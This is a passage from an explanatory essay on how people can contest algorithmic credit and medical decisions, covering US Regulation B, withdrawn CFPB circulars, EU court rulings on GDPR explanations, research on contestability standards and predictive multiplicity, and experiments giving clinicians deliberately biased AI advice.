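If a loan officer is involved, the reasons must come from the stage at which the application failed. If the applicant fails the scorecard, the reasons must be based on the scored factors. If the applicant passes but the officer refuses the application, they must be based on what the officer reviewed. If the score falls in a grey band, neither passing nor failing, and the officer then refuses the application, the CFPB requires reasons from both stages. These rules prevent the lender from blaming the model for a human judgement, or the reverse. But they don't require the lender to say which stage each reason came from, which an applicant would want to know before deciding whether to dispute a record or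 the officer's judgement of it.

A rule change in 2026 weakened one kind of objection to a credit refusal. An applicant who reads "length of residence" among the reasons might suspect that the factor disadvantages recent immigrants. Regulation B used to recognise claims based on such effects even if the lender intended no discrimination. A final rule of April 2026 removed that test, according to the summary on the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* page, and GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026) gives 21 July 2026 as the effective date. A neutral factor now violates the regulation only if the lender uses it as a proxy and intends to favour or disadvantage people based on a protected characteristic. Fair-housing groups and two companies that analyse lending models have sued to overturn the rule, according to Mondaq's *Advocacy Groups And Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised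 ECOA Rule*. The case was still pending in late August, according to Ballard Spahr's *Mortgage Banking Update* (2026). The summary of the rule lists no change to the duty to give reasons, so an applicant can still learn that a factor counted against her, but she has fewer legal arguments to make with that knowledge.

### Models without a scorecard and two withdrawn circulars

A scorecard adds up points for each factor, so a lender can find the reasons for a refusal by subtraction. Machine-learning models often combine factors in ways that are harder to separate. Suppose a model deducts 30 points from applicants who have both a short credit history and high card use, but nothing from applicants with only one of these. It also deducts 20 points for low income. An applicant has all three problems. If the lender removes one factor at a time, credit history and card use each appear to account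 for 30 points, and both rank above income. If it divides the joint deduction equally, they account for 15 points each and income ranks first. Both calculations are correct, but they produce different principal reasons.

The CFPB addressed complex models in two circulars, which are policy statements for the authorities that enforce consumer finance law. In the first, Circular 2022-03, the CFPB said a lender may not use a complex algorithm if doing so prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. A lender can't defend itself by saying it doesn't understand its own model. A footnote covers explanation methods applied after the fact, which include LIME. Because these methods approximate the model, lenders must be able to validate the approximation, and the CFPB warned that this may be impossible for less interpretable models.

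The second, the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), covers the sample forms in Regulation B, which include a checklist of common reasons. If none of the listed reasons is the true one, the lender must write in its own. In one of the CFPB's examples, an algorithm refuses an applicant because of her profession. Giving "insufficient projected income" as the reason would probably be unlawful, even if the lender considers the profession relevant to future income. In another, a lender cuts somebody's credit line because of where she shops. "Purchasing history" would probably be too vague a reason, and the lender would likely have to give details such as the type of shop or goods. Those details would let her check, for example, whether she ever bought anything at a pawnshop, while she could do very little with "purchasing history" alone.

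Neither circular is in force. The CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025 in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) notes that the withdrawals are not necessarily final, but the law firm Morgan Lewis still listed both circulars as withdrawn in April 2026 in its *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*. The CFPB's website is an unreliable guide to their status, because it has replaced the text of the 2023 circular with "Content has been archived" but has carried the full text of the 2022 circular with no notice of withdrawal.

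The withdrawal had limited effect because the circulars were never binding and the regulation they interpreted is still in force. *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), a summary by the National Consumer Law Center, says the notice doesn't question the content of any withdrawn document. That is slightly overstated, since the notice says many of the documents conflicted with the statutes and criticises one by name. But it doesn't specifically criticise the two circulars on credit refusals. The agency says it withdrew the guidance because it wants to reduce compliance burdens, plans less enforcement, and sees no reliance interest that requires keeping the guidance.

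A lender must still give specific and accurate reasons, and can't give the applicant's failure to reach a qualifying score as the reason. The rule against choosing the closest reason on a checklist also still applies, because it comes from an appendix to Regulation B. The CFPB has withdrawn the guidance that explicitly applied these rules to opaque models, including its warning about approximate explanations and its examples about professions and shopping. A lawyer can make the same arguments from the regulation, which contains no exception for algorithms. But the CFPB has said it will give low priority to enforcement against companies that don't follow the withdrawn guidance, so an applicant with a vague notice may have to look for help outside the agency.

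A Colorado law will give applicants additional rights, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). A person who receives an adverse automated decision will be able to ask for the personal data used in it, correct inaccurate data and request a human review to the extent commercially reasonable. A company that declines the review will have to justify doing so with specific evidence. The applicant with the wrong address history could find the error by requesting her data. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, although a federal court order temporarily restricts enforcement while a lawsuit continues.

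### The Dun & Bradstreet Austria ruling

Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles Europeans to a copy of the personal data a company is processing about them and, if the data came from somebody else, to any available information about the source. Article 16 lets them have inaccurate data corrected. For automated decisions, Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The GDPR doesn't define this phrase, and companies and applicants argued for years about how much it required.

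One of those arguments began in Austria, when a mobile phone operator refused to give a woman, called CK in the court papers, a contract costing €10 a month. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that assesses creditworthiness, had produced an automated assessment that her finances weren't good enough. CK wanted to know how the company had reached that result. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to tell her, but it objected that the information was a trade secret.

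In 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court held that Dun & Bradstreet had violated the GDPR because it hadn't given CK meaningful information or adequately explained why it couldn't. When she tried to have that judgment enforced, the Vienna city administration decided that the company had already told her enough. She challenged this in another court, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the company had to tell her. The Court of Justice answered on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22.

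The Court reasoned that the right is meant to help people contest automated decisions, and that a person can't do so effectively without understanding how the company reached the decision. The company must therefore explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her personal data. A general brochure about credit scoring would not be enough, because it wouldn't describe her data or how the company used them.

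The Court held that a company can't answer such a request with only a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, or with a detailed description of every step in the process. Even a complete and accurate answer of either kind wouldn't be concise and intelligible enough for the person who has to use it. Most applicants couldn't find the reason for their refusal in a formula with 400 terms, and even those who could would need the values that the company had entered for them.

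The explanation required depends on the case. The Court suggested that the Austrian court might accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result. For the applicant with 185 points, the lender could write that it used her payment record, card balances, income and address history, and that she would have passed with a total of 203 without the missed payment recorded in March. Unlike the American notice, this explanation would identify the entry and its effect. She could then check whether the missed payment was hers, and would know that correcting it would reverse the decision.

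This is a counterfactual explanation, so the problem of choosing among many true ones applies here too. The lender could truthfully tell the same applicant that 15 more points for income would have produced an approval, without mentioning the missed payment or the wrong address history. The Court didn't say which changes a company has to mention. An applicant who suspects an error should therefore also ask for a copy of her data. It would show that the lender recorded four years at her address, and she could object that the correct figure is twelve. She could use the explanation to see whether the correction matters.

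The Court asked for the principles that the company actually applied, but it didn't discuss explanations that only approximate the model, such as LIME's. A national court might accept a close approximation, but a poor one could name the wrong data, and the applicant would have no way to notice. The CFPB's withdrawn footnote about validating approximations was more explicit on this point than the European ruling.

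### Trade secrets

Companies often say that they can't explain a score without revealing their method. Austrian law generally excluded access when it would endanger a business or trade secret. The Court held that a member state can't decide the matter in advance with such a rule. A company that wants to withhold information because it is a trade secret, or because it contains other people's personal data, must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the applicant may see.

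CK was therefore not automatically entitled to Dun & Bradstreet's algorithm, but the company no longer decides alone what is secret. Someone independent can see the protected material and check whether the explanation matches it.

This arrangement can't catch every kind of error. A regulator with the full model can discover that a lender gave an applicant a false account of it, but the regulator doesn't know how long she has lived at her address. The applicant knows, but she can spot a mistake only if someone shows her the figure the lender used. It would make sense for authorities to be more cautious about releasing the model's weights than about releasing the applicant's own data, since she needs the data to find a factual error and can often object to it without knowing the weights.

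American law mostly avoids this conflict by requiring lenders to disclose less. A lender can name "card use" as a reason and keep its points, averages and pass mark secret. It has to name the factor even if a competitor would like to know it, but a list of up to four factors reveals little about how a model works.

### Which decisions European law covers

CK's right to an explanation of the logic depended on whether the decision was automated. Article 22 of the GDPR, which contains the right to contest, covers only fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Many credit decisions involve two companies, and each could try to shift responsibility for the decision to the other. The credit agency only calculates a score, and the bank that refuses the loan may not know how the agency did so.

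In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on credit scoring by the German agency SCHUFA (case C-634/21). A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA about her score. The agency told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the weights secret. The Court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led to a refusal. An applicant in this position can demand the explanation from the agency, which is the party able to give it.

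The ruling sets no percentage for "draws strongly". In Allegheny County, supervisors rejected about a third of the mandatory labels they saw. A lender whose staff overrode scores that often could reasonably argue that its decisions were not automated in this sense. The applicant could still get a copy of her data, but she might lose the explanation of the logic and her Article 22 right to contest the decision. Under Regulation B, human involvement would not affect her right to reasons.

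Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers more of these mixed decisions because it doesn't require the decision to be fully automated. It applies when somebody bases a decision on output from certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness but not those that detect fraud. If the decision significantly affects a person in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Article 86 doesn't give her a right to have the decision changed, and it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide a right to such an explanation.

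Applicants may not be able to rely on Article 86 yet. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date. Amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the obligations for high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those obligations, and the European Commission's original proposal for the amendments did not postpone it, so it could be read as already applying. However, the proposal did delay the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk, so a lender could argue that no credit model falls under Article 86 until December 2027.

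The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules member states must apply from 20 November 2026, may offer a more useful right for ordinary consumer loans. When a lender's assessment of creditworthiness involves automated processing, the consumer can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, put her view to a person and request a review of the decision. This applies even if a loan officer made the final choice. The directive doesn't cover mortgages.

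The 2026 amendments to the AI Act did not change people's rights under the GDPR, but a separate bill that the Commission proposed in November 2025 would. One change would let companies refuse access requests when people abuse the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. A lender might try to use this against an applicant who wants her file to dispute a refusal, although the right exists partly so that people can check whether their data are correct. Another change would clarify that a company can automate a decision necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. This would make automated refusals easier to justify, but the safeguards that let people contest them would remain.

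### What an applicant can dispute under each system

The table compares the two systems on the five grounds for disagreement. Its European entries apply when the applicant asks for her data as well as an explanation, and the decision counts as automated under the GDPR.

| Ground | United States, under Regulation B | European Union, under the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| An input is wrong | The reasons tell her which main factors to check. She has to find the underlying record herself, and an error in any other factor stays hidden. | She can see the recorded data and have errors corrected. The explanation may tell her whether a correction would change the result. |
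| A relevant fact is missing | She has to infer from the reasons what the lender didn't know. | She can compare her file with what she knows, and put the missing fact to a person. |
| The system is unreliable for this kind of case | The lender need not disclose any error rates. | The ruling doesn't require error rates either. |
| The conclusion doesn't follow | She learns which factor counted, but not necessarily in which direction. | She learns how the system used her data, so she can argue that the inference fails in her case. |
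| The standard is wrong | She can object to a factor named in the notice, but may not learn its weight or the pass mark. | She can object to the principles the company applied, although some details may stay secret. |

European applicants can dispute more than American ones, but only if they know to ask for an explanation. American lenders must give reasons after every refusal or tell applicants they have a right to them, even when a loan officer made the decision. Under the GDPR, a company generally has a month to answer a request, and can take two more months if the request is complex. The Court of Justice ruled in CK's case more than five years after an Austrian court first found that the company owed her an explanation. Few people would spend that long on a €10 phone contract, so most applicants will depend on what the company is willing to send in reply to one letter.

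Neither column includes error rates. An applicant can find out that "income" lowered her score, or even by how much, without learning whether the model tends to be wrong about people like her.

In the United States, Section 1002.9 requires a lender to give reasons for refusing credit, but not to reconsider the refusal when the applicant shows that one of those reasons was false. She may have to correct her credit report and apply again. In Europe, Article 22 gives an applicant the right to contest the decision and have a person review it, but sets no standard for how strong her evidence must be before that person has to change the result.

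## Which evidence is enough to overturn a decision

Article 22 lets a refused applicant contest an automated decision but doesn't specify how much she has to prove. Freiesleben and colleagues propose holding the bank to its own principles. If the bank aims to lend to people who will repay, and has decided how much risk to accept, it should reverse a refusal that conflicts with those commitments. They leave aside whether the commitments are fair. Huang and Grote ask for less, letting an applicant contest a decision once she can show a "serious possibility of error", because that is enough to make the bank look again.

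### Three decisions about one applicant

Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish between the decision a bank would make if it knew the future, the decision the true facts support, and the decision the bank actually makes.

Let y be 1 if applicant i would repay the loan and 0 if she wouldn't. The normatively correct decision is

d*(i) = y

where 1 means approval and 0 means refusal. "Normatively" refers to the bank's own aim of lending to people who repay, whether or not that aim is morally right.

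Nobody knows y when she applies, so the bank has to work with probabilities. Let p(x) be the true probability that a person with facts x repays, and τ the bank's threshold. The epistemically correct decision is

d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ, and 0 otherwise

The bank doesn't know p, and its facts may be wrong. Its actual decision uses the model's estimate p̂ and the recorded facts x̃:

d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, and 0 otherwise

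Suppose a bank's threshold for lending is a 0.80 probability of repayment, and 100 applicants each have a true probability of 0.75. Refusing all of them is epistemically correct, even though about 75 would have repaid. Those 75 refusals are normatively incorrect, but none of the applicants can prove it, and the bank accepted such mistakes when it chose the threshold.

An applicant can therefore claim that the bank made one of several kinds of error. Freiesleben and colleagues rank four of them from the strongest grounds for reversal to the weakest.

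| Level | Condition | What it means for a refused applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | d̂(x̃) ≠ d*(i) | She would have repaid. |
| Epistemic contestability | d̂(x̃) ≠ d(x) | Her true facts put her above the threshold. |
| Somewhere contestability | d̂(z) ≠ d(z) for some z close to x̃ | The model makes the wrong decision for some similar application, which may not be hers. |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | p̂(z) ≠ p(z) for some z close to x̃ | The model gets a probability wrong for some similar application, but every decision may still be right. |

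If the recorded facts are correct, epistemic contestability implies somewhere contestability, which implies somewhere inaccuracy. The reverse implications don't hold, so an applicant who has proved an error nearby still has to show that it affects her.

### Errors in the neighbourhood

Researchers have often suggested that people have grounds to contest a decision when its explanation clashes with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, even if common sense is right, such a clash establishes only one of the bottom two levels. Their examples use the German Credit dataset, which describes 1,000 borrowers, 700 of them good risks.

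In the first example, the model refused an applicant who asked for 1,344 but would have approved a request for 1,382. If two such similar requests deserve the same decision, the model is wrong about one of them, but the mistake may be the approval. If the true probability of repayment is about 0.70 for both requests and the threshold is 0.80, the refusal was correct, and fixing the model would not get her the loan. A small difference can also justify different decisions, since a bank may approve an 18-year-old and refuse an otherwise identical 17-year-old who can't legally sign.

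The model in this example was a decision tree that the researchers allowed to grow without limit. Its accuracy was 68%, slightly worse than approving everybody. The proof doesn't depend on this, but a model a bank would use might produce fewer such oddities.

LIME gave the same applicant's requested amount a weight of +0.0614, so asking for more money improved her chances. Suppose that larger loans are in fact riskier. The model must then have some probabilities wrong near her application, provided that LIME's linear formula fits the model closely enough:

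LF < Var(wₖπₖ)

Here LF is the average squared gap between LIME's formula and the model, and wₖπₖ is how much the requested amount contributes to that formula across the altered applications. If the fit is worse than this, the strange weight may come from LIME's approximation and not from the model. The proof also requires LIME to vary the features independently.

A model can make the right decisions even if it gets the direction of a feature's effect wrong. Suppose the true probability of repayment is 0.60 for a loan of €10,000 and 0.58 for €11,000, while the model estimates 0.50 and 0.53. It wrongly treats the larger loan as safer, but if approval requires a probability of at least 0.80, it correctly refuses both.

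The third method, anchors, looks for a short list of conditions under which the model almost always makes the same decision for similar people. For one refused applicant, the conditions were a loan of more than 31 months and a low code for the status of her checking account. The model refused all 83 people in the training data who met them. Freiesleben and colleagues compare this anchor with a rule that people who apply for such long loans should get them if their savings code is high enough. Ten people in the training data met the conditions of both the anchor and the rule. If the rule is sound, the model was wrong about those ten, but this doesn't show whether it was wrong to refuse an applicant with low savings.

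An applicant with high savings is in a better position, because her refusal was wrong if the rule is sound and she meets its conditions. But she could have worked this out from the rule, her savings and the refusal letter, so the anchor adds nothing to her case.

### Evidence about the applicant's own case

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify a reversal: wrong input values, neglected facts, and disagreement between equally good models.

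A loan applicant earns €42,000 a year, but the bank recorded €24,000. From that figure, the model estimates a repayment probability of 0.71, below the approval threshold of 0.80. She sends her tax return, and the bank reruns the model with the correct income. The estimate rises to 0.86, so the bank should now approve the loan.

She had to establish both that her income is €42,000 and that the correction changes the decision. If she also had large debts, the estimate might have risen only to 0.77, and the refusal would have stood even though the file was wrong.

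The formal version of this argument assumes that the model makes the epistemically correct decision whenever it has the right facts, which no real model does. But a bank that relied on the model to refuse her can hardly reject the model's answer once her income is corrected, unless it has a specific reason to think the model is unreliable at the new figure.

To find out whether a correction matters, applicants need to be able to submit a limited set of alternative inputs and see the model's estimates, which Freiesleben and colleagues call what-if access. A counterfactual explanation gives them only one such result, and the bank usually chooses which one.

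**A neglected fact.** Now suppose the income on file is correct, but the applicant has signed a contract for a better-paid job. Write E for facts that the model didn't use. They are overruling evidence if the correct decision changes when the bank considers them:

d_X(x) ≠ d_{X,E}(x, e)

The refusal may have been correct given the recorded facts alone, but not once the contract is also considered. Freiesleben and colleagues appeal to the principle of total evidence, that people should base their beliefs on everything they know.

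They support this with a theorem that giving an ideal model more facts never increases the average number of normatively incorrect decisions it makes. As stated, the theorem holds only for a threshold of 0.5. Suppose 200 applicants look identical and 85% of them would repay. With a threshold of 0.80, the bank approves everyone and makes 30 mistakes, all of them bad loans. New evidence then divides the applicants into 100 people with a repayment probability of 0.95 and 100 with 0.75. The bank refuses the second group and makes about 80 mistakes: five bad loans and 75 refusals of people who would have repaid.

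The new evidence still helps the bank. A threshold of 0.80 makes sense if a bad loan costs four times as much as a missed good one. If each missed good loan costs 1 unit, the bank's total cost falls from 120 (30 bad loans × 4) to 95 (5 bad loans × 4, plus 75 missed good loans). The theorem therefore supports considering more evidence to reduce the bank's costs, but it doesn't guarantee fewer wrongful refusals.

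The bank also has no model that includes the contract, so it can't rerun the application. The applicant must persuade somebody that the new job raises her repayment probability above 0.80. Freiesleben and colleagues expect this to become a negotiation. They argue that the bank should be especially willing to listen when the model performs poorly or its prediction for her is uncertain.

Developers make some arbitrary choices when they train a model, such as the random seed that starts the process. Different choices can produce models that are about equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity, and they call a collection of equally good models a Rashomon set, after the 1950 film in which several people give incompatible accounts of the same crime.

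Suppose the bank trains 100 such models, and 70 refuse the applicant while 30 approve her. If she should get the loan, 70 models are wrong, and if she shouldn't, 30 are. A model drawn at random from the set is therefore wrong about her with a probability of at least

θ = min(share that approve, share that refuse) = 0.30

This assumes that her recorded facts are correct and that the bank has no good reason to think its chosen model is better than the others. The facts need to be checked before the models are compared, because if all 100 models are given an income of €24,000, they may all refuse someone who earns €42,000.

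The bound θ cannot exceed one half, and it doesn't show which models are wrong. It would also be 0.30 if 70 models approved the applicant and 30 refused her. But if the bank used one of those 30, she would have a much stronger complaint than someone whom most of the models refuse. Banks should therefore report both shares and which one includes their own model.

*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), a study of medical prediction, stresses that multiplicity concerns whether a prediction could have been different, not whether it is correct. If 30 of 100 equally valid models would approve a loan applicant, the decision to refuse her depended partly on an arbitrary choice of model. This is a good reason to reconsider the decision, but a weak reason to approve the loan without learning more about her.

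The three kinds of evidence are in different hands, and they don't cost the same to produce.

| Evidence | Who holds it | What producing it takes |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong input value | The bank has the record, and the applicant usually has the proof that it is wrong. | A copy of the file, a document such as a tax return, and a rerun of the model |
| A neglected fact | The applicant | A document from her, and the time of somebody at the bank who can judge it |
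| Disagreement between models | The bank or its software supplier | Training the alternative models and checking that they are accurate and fair |

Only the third kind of evidence is entirely out of the applicant's reach, but it may be easier to produce than it sounds. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) used criminal-justice data and small decision trees to test how many models are needed to find conflicting predictions. With 500 models, about 48% of people received at least one conflicting prediction. A complete search that found more than two million models raised this only to about 52%. Larger models would take more computation to retrain.

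What-if access has a different drawback, since competitors could use the answers to learn how the model works. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that their proposals would burden banks, but reply that a right to contest is useless without evidence. If providing any evidence is too great a burden for a bank, they question whether it should automate the decision at all.

### Enough for a review

Huang and Grote distinguish a triggering standard, which evidence meets if it justifies a review, from an overturn standard, which requires enough evidence to change the decision. They adopt the triggering standard. They give no numerical threshold for a serious possibility of error, because what counts as compelling depends on the law and the setting.

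A simple calculation shows why the two standards differ. Let q be the probability that a refusal is wrong, L the loss from leaving a wrong refusal in place, and c the cost of a review. If the review would reliably find the error, it is worthwhile when

q × L > c

If an error causes a €500 loss and a review costs €50, any chance of error above 10% justifies a review. Approving the loan still requires a repayment probability above 0.80. The table applies both standards to the evidence discussed so far.

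| What the applicant can show | Review? | Reversal? |
|---|---|---|
| The model would have approved a slightly larger loan | Possibly, if the bank can't explain the jump | No |
| Her income is wrong in the file | Yes | Only if the corrected figure changes the result |
| She has a contract for a better-paid job | Yes | If it raises her repayment probability above the threshold |
| 30 of 100 equally good models approve her | Yes, at the costs above | No, without further evidence |

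Much of the apparent disagreement between the two papers disappears once we separate the standards. Huang and Grote think a counterfactual can help Yaojun, the vegan with thalassemia, contest his predicted risk of fatigue. Freiesleben and colleagues could agree, because the counterfactual shows him that the prediction depends on his diet, and his diagnosis is the overruling evidence that could reverse it. The papers also agree that applicants should be able to check the record itself.

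A complaint about discrimination needs different evidence from a complaint about accuracy. Suppose a rejected job applicant learns that he would have got an interview if he had been white. This counterfactual is direct evidence for his complaint that the decision depended on his race, so he doesn't need to show that the model misjudged his ability. The proof that counterfactuals reveal only nearby errors concerns accuracy, so it doesn't apply to his complaint, and Freiesleben and colleagues explicitly set ethical objections aside. The papers differ here in what they count as an error, and changing the standard of proof would not reconcile them.

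Freiesleben and colleagues assume that the bank wants to correct its mistakes, while Huang and Grote worry that it will choose explanations that hide them. An applicant might have to test many combinations of changes to their protected characteristics to find discrimination. For example, a model could reject a Black woman, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were changed, but accept a white man with the same qualifications. With three protected characteristics and one alternative value for each, there are seven combinations to test.

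Huang and Grote therefore want applicants to choose their own queries, with help from case workers who know the law and the model. This is close to what-if access. Both papers propose limiting the number of queries. Huang and Grote explain that someone with enough answers could reconstruct the model or infer private information.

### Too many contestable decisions?

If any difference between the outputs of equally good models were enough to contest a decision, 48% of the people in the criminal-justice data could contest theirs, which would overwhelm most review procedures. But that 48% includes people for whom only one model out of 500 gave a different output (θ = 0.002).

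Frohnapfel and colleagues offer a way to ignore such trivial disagreements. Their conflict ratio c(x) is the share of models on the smaller side, the same quantity that Freiesleben and colleagues use to estimate θ. (Meding is an author of both papers.) They then count only the people whose conflict ratio is above a chosen level δ:

A_δ = (number of people with c(x) > δ) / (number of people)

A bank with the review costs above might start with δ = 0.10. It could then estimate its caseload before promising anyone a review.

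The caseload also depends on which models count as equally good. In an experiment on predicting employment, Frohnapfel and colleagues included models up to ten percentage points less accurate than the best, which was right 77.6% of the time. A bank could reasonably prefer its best model to one that is 68% accurate, and the bound θ wouldn't apply to that comparison.

*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) found less conflict with a stricter definition, which allowed a margin of one percentage point instead of ten. Singh and Castillo built 78 alternatives to the risk tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. All 78 models agreed about nearly 70% of people, and two models drawn at random agreed 91% of the time. Most of the disagreement concerned people close to the threshold. Singh and Castillo suggest that the other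 requirements they placed on the models, such as never raising somebody's risk score because of progress in rehabilitation, may have reduced the disagreement.

They also tested a policy, which they call a "built-in appeal", that skips the review and gives each person the lowest risk score that any of the models produces. Compared with the single models they started from, it wrongly labelled fewer people as likely to reoffend (27.8% of those who didn't, down from 43.0%) but missed more of those who did (31.1%, up from 17.0%). For the 1,881 people in the test, that is roughly 200 fewer false alarms and 80 more missed reoffenders. The tool now in use missed 84.3% of the people who reoffended.

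Singh and Castillo justify the policy by the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant. This principle is harder to apply to loans, because a bank that approved everyone accepted by at least one model would make more bad loans, and some of the borrowers would be worse off. Frohnapfel and colleagues instead recommend human oversight for high-conflict cases, which fits the triggering standard better. The reviewer would still need the applicant's file and any facts the applicant wants to add, because a reviewer can't tell what to check from a conflict ratio of 0.40.

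## Doctors given misleading diagnostic advice

A doctor reviewing an AI system's advice has plenty of evidence of her own, including the patient's history, test results and X-rays. Like Allegheny County's call screeners, she may be able to tell that the system is wrong without an explanation of its output. When researchers tested this by deliberately giving doctors bad advice, the doctors usually followed enough of it to do worse than they had alone.

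### A model that treated old age as pneumonia

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published one of these experiments in the medical journal *JAMA* in December 2023. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states and showed them descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). A patient could have several of these conditions or none, so each case required three judgements.

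The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, reports that each clinician saw two cases without AI advice, six with a model's ratings and one with advice from a hypothetical colleague. The researchers randomly chose 226 clinicians to see a heatmap with the ratings, while the other 231 saw the ratings alone. Three of each clinician's cases came with advice from a deliberately biased model, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024), a US government summary. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the university's own account by Malcom and Smith, gives the example of a model that rated pneumonia as likely if the patient was 80 or older.

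Without advice, the clinicians got 73% of their judgements right. The table shows how far this changed, in percentage points.

| Advice | Rating alone | Rating with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Neither Malcom and Smith nor The Hospitalist gives confidence intervals for these changes. Healthcare Dive reports that adding heatmaps to the biased advice improved accuracy by 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant. The biased ratings lowered accuracy mainly by leading clinicians to diagnose conditions that patients didn't have.

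Biased advice lowered the clinicians' accuracy much more than good advice raised it. If the same effects held in a hospital, a model without heatmaps would lower its users' average accuracy once about a fifth of their cases came with biased advice.

### What a highlighted region can tell a doctor

A heatmap is a feature attribution for images. It colours the areas that most affected the model's output. The US Food and Drug Administration has urged developers to let clinicians review a model's reasoning, and heatmaps are one way of trying to do this.

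When the model was biased, the heatmaps highlighted parts of the X-ray that were irrelevant to the diagnosis. For patients over 80, for example, they highlighted low bone density. The researchers had meant this to be obvious. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team expected participants to notice that the model was behaving incorrectly and stop relying on it.

But noticing this takes several steps. A clinician who sees colour over the ribs has to realise that the model is responding to bone, that bones thin with age, and that the model may therefore be using age as a sign of pneumonia. She then has to set the rating aside and diagnose the patient herself. Ribs also overlap the lungs on a chest X-ray, so a clinician in a hurry could mistake the coloured patch for a problem in the lung.

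Even if the doctor works all this out, she learns only that the model had a poor basis for its rating. The patient may still have pneumonia, as many 80-year-olds with respiratory failure do.

A heatmap that highlights a sensible region can be harder to question. Suppose it highlights a white patch at the base of the right lung, and the model rates pneumonia as likely. The patch could be an infection or fluid caused by heart failure. The heatmap could look the same whether the model is right or wrong, because it shows which area affected the rating but not how the model interpreted that area.

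The clinician would learn more from the model's error rate among patients over 80. If the biased model rates pneumonia as likely for everyone in this age group, then

P(pneumonia | high rating, age 80+) = P(pneumonia | age 80+)

She learns from the rating only that the patient is at least 80, which is already in the chart. She would see the problem if she were warned that the model gave high ratings to all 200 patients over 80 who turned out not to have pneumonia. It would also help if the software named the finding behind its rating, such as "infection in the right lower lung", so that she could check the X-ray and the blood tests for signs of it.

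Heatmaps may add little even when the advice is good. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and highlighting. The improvement from adding highlighting was not significant.

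The Michigan team ran its survey in 2022 and early 2023, so its results are weak evidence of how accurate current image models are. The limits of heatmaps are less likely to have changed, since a more accurate model doesn't make a coloured patch easier to interpret.

### Hiding the wrong advice

If clinicians can't recognise bad advice, perhaps the software should withhold it. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on 259 clinicians, using the same three conditions. Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. One group saw all the model's predictions. For the other group, the message "the model defers to you" replaced every wrong prediction and a few correct ones. The researchers used the correct diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, so their filter was much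 better than one a hospital could buy.

The results below cover only the predictions that the filter picked out, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Correct treatment decisions | Conditions left untreated | Absent conditions treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% (47–75) | 31% (22–42) | 40% (18–67) |
| Wrong advice shown | 50% (36–65) | 41% (31–53) | 55% (28–79) |
| Advice withheld | 55% (40–69) | 42% (31–53) | 41% (19–68) |

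The intervals are wide and overlap, but a statistical model that adjusted for differences between patients and between clinicians showed that wrong advice clearly reduced accuracy. Withholding the wrong advice brought unnecessary treatment back to the level without AI, but clinicians still left significantly more conditions untreated than when they worked alone.

When the model didn't rate a condition, the doctors may have taken this as a sign that the patient didn't have it. Everyone in this group had ticked a box saying that the model "may or may not believe the patient has the condition", but they may not have remembered this during a case. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the conditions the model did rate came to mind more easily. In respiratory failure, failing to treat a condition may do more harm than treating one unnecessarily, so a filter that reduces unnecessary treatment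 but leaves more conditions untreated isn't automatically safer.

Clinicians who had used decision-support software before seemed to cope better when the model withheld its advice. Their rate of untreated conditions rose by 2 points, compared with 13 points for clinicians who hadn't used such software. However, the experienced users were also older and more likely to be physicians, and the researchers didn't test whether the difference between the two increases was significant.

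### Accepting part of a recommendation

A doctor can agree with only part of a treatment plan. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues watched 24 intensive-care clinicians use AI advice on sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The clinicians had to decide whether to change the patient's intravenous fluids and whether to change the dose of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

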